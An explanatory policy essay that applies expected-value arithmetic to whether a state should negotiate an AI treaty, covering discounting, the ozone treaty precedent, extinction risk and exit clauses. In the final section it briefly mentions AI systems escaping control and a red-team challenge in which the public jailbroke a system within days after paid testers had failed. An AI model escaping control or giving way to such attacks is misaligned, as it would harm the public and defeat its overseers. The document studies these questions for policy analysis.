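A government deciding whether to negotiate an AI treaty must compare a small, certain expense now with much larger gains and losses that may never happen. One way to compare them is to multiply each gain or loss by its probability. By that standard, negotiating is worthwhile for a state if

*q*(*rL* + *I* − *K* − *F* − *S*) > *N*

Here *N* is what the state spends on the negotiations, and *q* is the probability that they produce a treaty binding the states that matter. *L* is what the state would lose in a disaster, and *r* is how much the treaty would lower the disaster's probability, so *rL* is the expected loss the treaty would avoid. *I* is the value of what the state would learn about other countries' AI. The treaty's costs are *K* for running it, *F* for forgone benefits and *S* for the harm from leaked secrets. All amounts are present values,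 meaning what future gains and losses are worth today.

The state incurs *N* even if the talks fail. The terms in the brackets apply only if the talks succeed, so *q* multiplies all of them.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that *N* is $50 million, enough to employ 20 officials for ten years at $250,000 a year each. The talks have a 5% chance of success, and a disaster would cost the state $1 trillion. *K* is $300 million, roughly what the United States would pay towards the inspectorate over six years in the earlier budget. *I*, *F* and *S* are zero.

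If negotiations have a one in 20 chance of success, the state can expect to spend $1 billion on them for each treaty it gets. Running costs bring the total to $1.3 billion, which is 0.13% of the $1 trillion a disaster would cost. The treaty is therefore worth pursuing if it would lower the probability of disaster by more than 0.13 percentage points, for example from 5% to below 4.87%.

If the treaty also costs the state $30 billion in forgone benefits, about 0.1% of one year's American output, the required reduction in danger rises to about 3.1 percentage points. The treaty would then have to cut a 5% danger to below 1.9%. Starting from this case, the table changes one figure at a time.

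| Change | Fall in probability needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 points |
| Negotiations cost ten times as much | 4.0 points |
| The chance of success is 1% instead of 5% | 3.5 points |
| Running costs are ten times as high | 3.4 points |
| Forgone benefits are ten times as high | 30 points |
| The disaster is ten times as costly | 0.3 points |

Diplomatic costs significantly affect a government's decision only when joining a treaty would mean giving up almost nothing, as with a treaty on incident reports. In the first version of the example, these costs account for more than three-quarters of the $1.3 billion. For other treaties, the decision depends on the benefits the government would forgo and on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

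A low chance of success is also a weak reason not to negotiate. If the treaty would lower the danger by 5 points, it would be worth $19.7 billion to the state after its costs. Even a 1% chance of that is worth $197 million, almost four times the cost of the talks.

Forgone benefits are very hard to estimate. Chatham House cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's conservative estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.5% over ten years. If this gain built up evenly and a ten-year halt to frontier training cost the United States a fifth of it, the loss would be about $165 billion before discounting. To justify that loss, the halt would have to lower the probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 17 percentage points, or by 83 points if it cost the whole gain. Someone who supports a long halt must therefore expect a disaster far worse than $1 trillion, or think that the halt would cost very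 little.

The formula also assumes that the state limits its AI only if the others do. If it went first, it would certainly lose $30 billion for a 5% chance of a treaty. Unless its own restraint made the world safer, the treaty would have to lower the danger by about 60 points to be worth that loss. A clause that delays a treaty's start until enough states have ratified it can therefore save an early member far more than the whole cost of the negotiations.

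### Good for the world, bad for one state

A treaty can benefit the world as a whole and still be a bad bargain for a state whose cooperation it needs. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $4 trillion, including $1 trillion for the United States. A limit on AI training would lower the probability of the disaster by 2 percentage points, and the United States would bear the entire cost, $30 billion in forgone benefits. The limit would reduce the world's expected losses by $80 billion, for a net gain of $50 billion. But it would reduce the United States' expected losses by only $20 billion, leaving the country $10 billion worse off.

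Other countries would gain $60 billion, so they could pay the United States $20 billion and everyone would still be better off. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that states can usually find such a division if cooperation produces a net gain. He thinks enforcement is harder, because no outside authority can make a country keep paying or keep to the limit. Asking poorer countries to compensate the richest one would also be politically awkward.

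By the same arithmetic, a country can support a treaty that is bad for the world. If the United States gave up $100 billion in benefits and other countries gave up nothing, the world would lose $20 billion overall, but the other countries would still gain $60 billion. Support from countries without an AI industry is therefore not strong evidence that a limit is worth its cost.

A government should also count only the difference its own membership makes. If the treaty would go ahead without Luxembourg, *r* for Luxembourg is close to zero, even if the treaty greatly reduces the danger. For the United States or China, *r* is close to the treaty's whole effect.

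### Discounting and elections

Governments usually count a future dollar as worth less than a dollar today, partly because money invested now would grow. At a yearly discount rate of *d*, a loss of *X* in *t* years has a present value of *X*/(1 + *d*)ᵗ. At 2%, a $1 trillion disaster in 50 years counts as about $370 billion today. At 6%, it counts as only $54 billion.

The table shows how much a treaty would have to lower the probability of that disaster to justify costs with a present value of $31.3 billion, as in the example.

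| When the disaster would happen | At a 2% discount rate | At a 6% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 3.8 points | 5.6 points |
| In 50 years | 8.4 points | 58 points |

Officials can therefore change the result of a cost-benefit analysis by choosing a different discount rate. The American government's estimate of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide was $42 under Obama, $7 or less in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden, and much of the variation came from discount rates (Kemp and Van Doren, 2025). The estimate also changed because Trump's officials counted only harm inside the United States rather than global harm. Sunstein and Rowell found that American agencies had used rates from 3% to 10%, and that one agency sometimes used different rates for no apparent reason.

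A government that didn't discount at all could always justify investing its money and saving more lives later, so it might never spend any. This is a problem for refusing to discount, which some people favor because they think it is unfair to count later generations for less. Viscusi (2006) argues in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* that both refusing to discount and giving later generations a special rate lead to inconsistencies. He would discount every effect at the return on a riskless investment.

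The dispute over the discount rate matters less to people who expect an AI disaster within ten years than to those who expect one in 50 years. A high rate doesn't always count against a treaty, because many of AI's benefits are also in the future. If the danger is near and the best medicines from AI are decades away, a high rate reduces the estimated cost of limiting AI more than the estimated benefit.

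Elections favour refusal more consistently. Suppose a treaty would lower the danger by 4 points, spread evenly over 20 years, and that this safety is worth $40 billion but costs $30 billion in forgone benefits. A president with four years left in office would see only $8 billion of the safety, but $15 billion of the losses if half of them fell in those years. Voters would also notice a cancelled data centre but not a disaster the treaty had prevented.

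### The American sums for the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case in which a government's own figures strongly favoured joining a treaty. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reproduces the American estimates from a book by Barrett. They cover benefits and costs to the United States alone, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
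| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same limits, adopted only by the United States | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

The estimates come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) predicted that without controls, the world would lose half or more of its ozone layer by the end of the 21st century. This would cause about 3.7 million extra deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075. The agency valued each life at $3 million and used a discount rate of 2%. Almost all of the benefits came from avoided skin cancers.

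The discount rate affected the results more than any other assumption the agency tested, but even at 6%, the avoided cancer deaths were worth about 12 times what the controls cost. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio 2003) argues that treating generations equally made every reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favour regulation. The 12-to-1 result suggests that regulation would still have been justified if future generations had been given much less weight.

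The EPA published this analysis in August 1988, after the United States had ratified the treaty, so the document can't have persuaded anyone to join. But an earlier study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion. Sunstein quotes a senior participant who called it "a major break" in the dispute within Reagan's government.

In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, Lieberman objects that the danger was much smaller than people claimed and the costs were substantial. He may be right that the benefits were overstated. Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate of only 333,500 skin cancer deaths avoided by 2060, less than a tenth of the American figure, although it covers a much shorter period. But a tenth of the official estimate of American benefits would still be more than five times the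 costs, even with costs of $65 billion, the EPA's highest figure for an even stricter option.

For the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, influential analyses suggested that the United States would lose by joining even if every party complied, according to Sunstein. He reports the figures as what officials believed, without endorsing them, and notes that some researchers thought the analyses understated the benefits. The United States helped lead the first treaty and rejected Kyoto, which suggests that perceived national costs and benefits had a lot of influence.

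An AI treaty has some of the ozone treaty's promise but lacks most of its advantages. The EPA could estimate deaths from ozone loss because scientists had studied how ultraviolet light causes cancer. Nobody has comparable data on how a larger training run changes the chance of a disaster. Companies were also developing substitutes for the banned chemicals, so people could keep their refrigerators, and American producers hoped to sell the substitutes abroad. Frontier training has no obvious substitute, and the leading American developers would probably lose more from a limit on it than anyone else.

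The United States would also have gained from limiting the chemicals without other countries, but it would gain much less from limiting AI that way. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might provide about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might provide a couple of years if they couldn't enforce it in other countries.

The ozone case shows that governments will sometimes act before they are certain. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate that the protocol was extraordinary because it imposed large short-term costs to guard against "speculative future dangers" (Benedick 2005). But scientists could describe and partly measure those dangers.

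### Unknown probabilities and enormous losses

The least certain number in the formula is *r*, the part of the danger that a particular treaty would remove. Expert surveys don't supply it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task. That is an estimate of the total danger, which *r* can't exceed. *r* is also harder to judge.

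If a government puts the chance of disaster at 2%, no treaty can lower it by 3.1 points. If it puts the chance at 10%, the treaty in the example has to cut that chance by about a third. McBride and Thierer could therefore agree with Scher and colleagues about every cost and still reach the opposite conclusion.

A treaty can be worth joining even when *r* is uncertain. If a government thinks a treaty has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of lowering the danger by 40 points, the average reduction is 4 points, which is enough to justify joining in the example. But a treaty could also increase the danger, perhaps by moving work into secret laboratories. With an 80% chance of lowering the danger by 5 points and a 20% chance of raising it by 8, the average reduction is only 2.4 points, so the state should refuse.

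Human extinction creates a different problem, because the loss is so large that even a small reduction in its probability can justify a very large cost. If each of 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, *L* is $3,400 trillion. A halt that cost $825 billion would then be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by one chance in 4,000. Scher and colleagues similarly point out that people accept strict controls on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than extinction and would kill millions of times fewer people.

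An opponent could use the same method to claim that a treaty raises the chance of extinction by one in 4,000, because states could go to war over a suspected secret project. Nobody can measure probabilities this small well enough to say which effect is larger. So when the possible loss is enormous, the most important question is whether the treaty would lower the danger at all.

But supporters of a halt don't have to rely on tiny probabilities. If the chance of extinction is 10% and a treaty would remove a tenth of it, *r* is one percentage point, 40 times the one in 4,000 above. The argument is strong if both numbers are roughly right, and people who reject it usually dispute the 10%.

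### Lives that AI could save, and controls that last

A treaty that limits AI could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. McBride and Thierer point out that AI already speeds up research, improves health care and strengthens defences against cyberattacks. Suppose a limit delayed by five years treatments that would save 10,000 Americans a year, and the disaster it guarded against would kill a million Americans. Counting only American lives, the limit would have to lower the probability of the disaster by more than 5 percentage points to save more people than died because of the delay.

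Better AI could also prevent other disasters, such as pandemics, so *r* should account for any disasters that a limit on AI would make more likely. Exempting specialised medical systems, as MIRI's draft does, would reduce these losses. The exemption would help more if specialised systems could do most of what a more capable general model would.

The formula leaves out the abuse of power, but a term for it is easy to add. A government that tracks chips and interviews researchers could use the same powers against political opponents, and might keep them after the danger has passed. If the controls have a 1% chance of leading to repression as bad as the disaster, the treaty has to lower the chance of disaster by one extra percentage point to compensate. If a race to superintelligence carries the greater risk of repression, as Scher and colleagues believe, the adjustment would favor the treaty.

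### The price of waiting

A government that is unsure might prefer to wait, as European governments did in the early ozone talks. Waiting is attractive if better evidence is likely to arrive soon, but a disaster might happen first, and a treaty might become less effective. Scher and colleagues warn that chips may spread, the supply chain may become less concentrated, and AI may start to speed up its own development. Each of these changes would make a limit harder to check.

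Suppose there is a 50% chance that the danger is serious, in which case a treaty would be worth $80 billion in safety. Otherwise it would be worth nothing. The treaty would run for ten years and cost $3 billion a year in forgone benefits. After two years, the government would learn whether the danger was serious. The table gives the results in billions of dollars and leaves out the smaller costs.

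| Choice | If the danger is serious | If it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join for ten years | 50 | −30 | 10 |
| Join, with a right to leave after two years | 50 | −6 | 22 |
| Wait two years, with no loss of safety | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Wait two years, and get only $50 billion of safety | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Waiting is the best choice if the delay does no harm. But joining now with a right to leave gives the government most of the same benefit and protects it in the meantime. Waiting is better than joining on those terms only if a treaty signed two years later would keep more than 92.5% of its effect.

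Chatham House expects that a lasting system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing has become more politically damaging than cooperating. If so, the harm from waiting includes the crisis itself. A government can reduce that harm by negotiating a text and testing inspections before it is ready to accept limits. This preparation would cost little compared with the other sums here, and states could then act within weeks of an incident instead of starting years of talks.

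### Review and exit clauses

Finke proposes a five-year treaty. During that time, a new organisation would draft "relaxation conditions", which say when developers may safely use more computing power. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more or end it. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

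A fixed term limits both the forgone benefits and the damage from controls that turn out to be unnecessary. It could also make governments more willing to join, which raises *q*. But easy exit makes a treaty less likely to last, so a government counting the benefits of an exit clause should also lower its estimate of *r*.

Developers might also spend the treaty's last year buying chips and preparing huge training runs for the day the limit expires. Finke recognises this problem and notes that an expiry date would give companies an obvious moment to lobby governments against renewal. A treaty that ended suddenly could lead to a more intense race than the one it interrupted. Raising the limit in steps would reduce this danger, but only if the parties could agree on when each step was safe.

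Such agreement would be difficult. One possible condition is that an AI system resists people its developers pay to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a test in which participants spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Treaty parties relying on the first result would have relaxed the limit too early.

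The treaty must also say what happens if the parties disagree about whether to continue it. If it ends unless everyone renews it, one state can remove the limit just as AI is becoming more dangerous. If it continues until everyone agrees to end it, one state can keep the others under controls they no longer think they need. While the United States leads, it might worry more about being held to an unnecessary limit, because its developers would lose the most. If China caught up, the United States could come to worry more about another state ending the limit too early.
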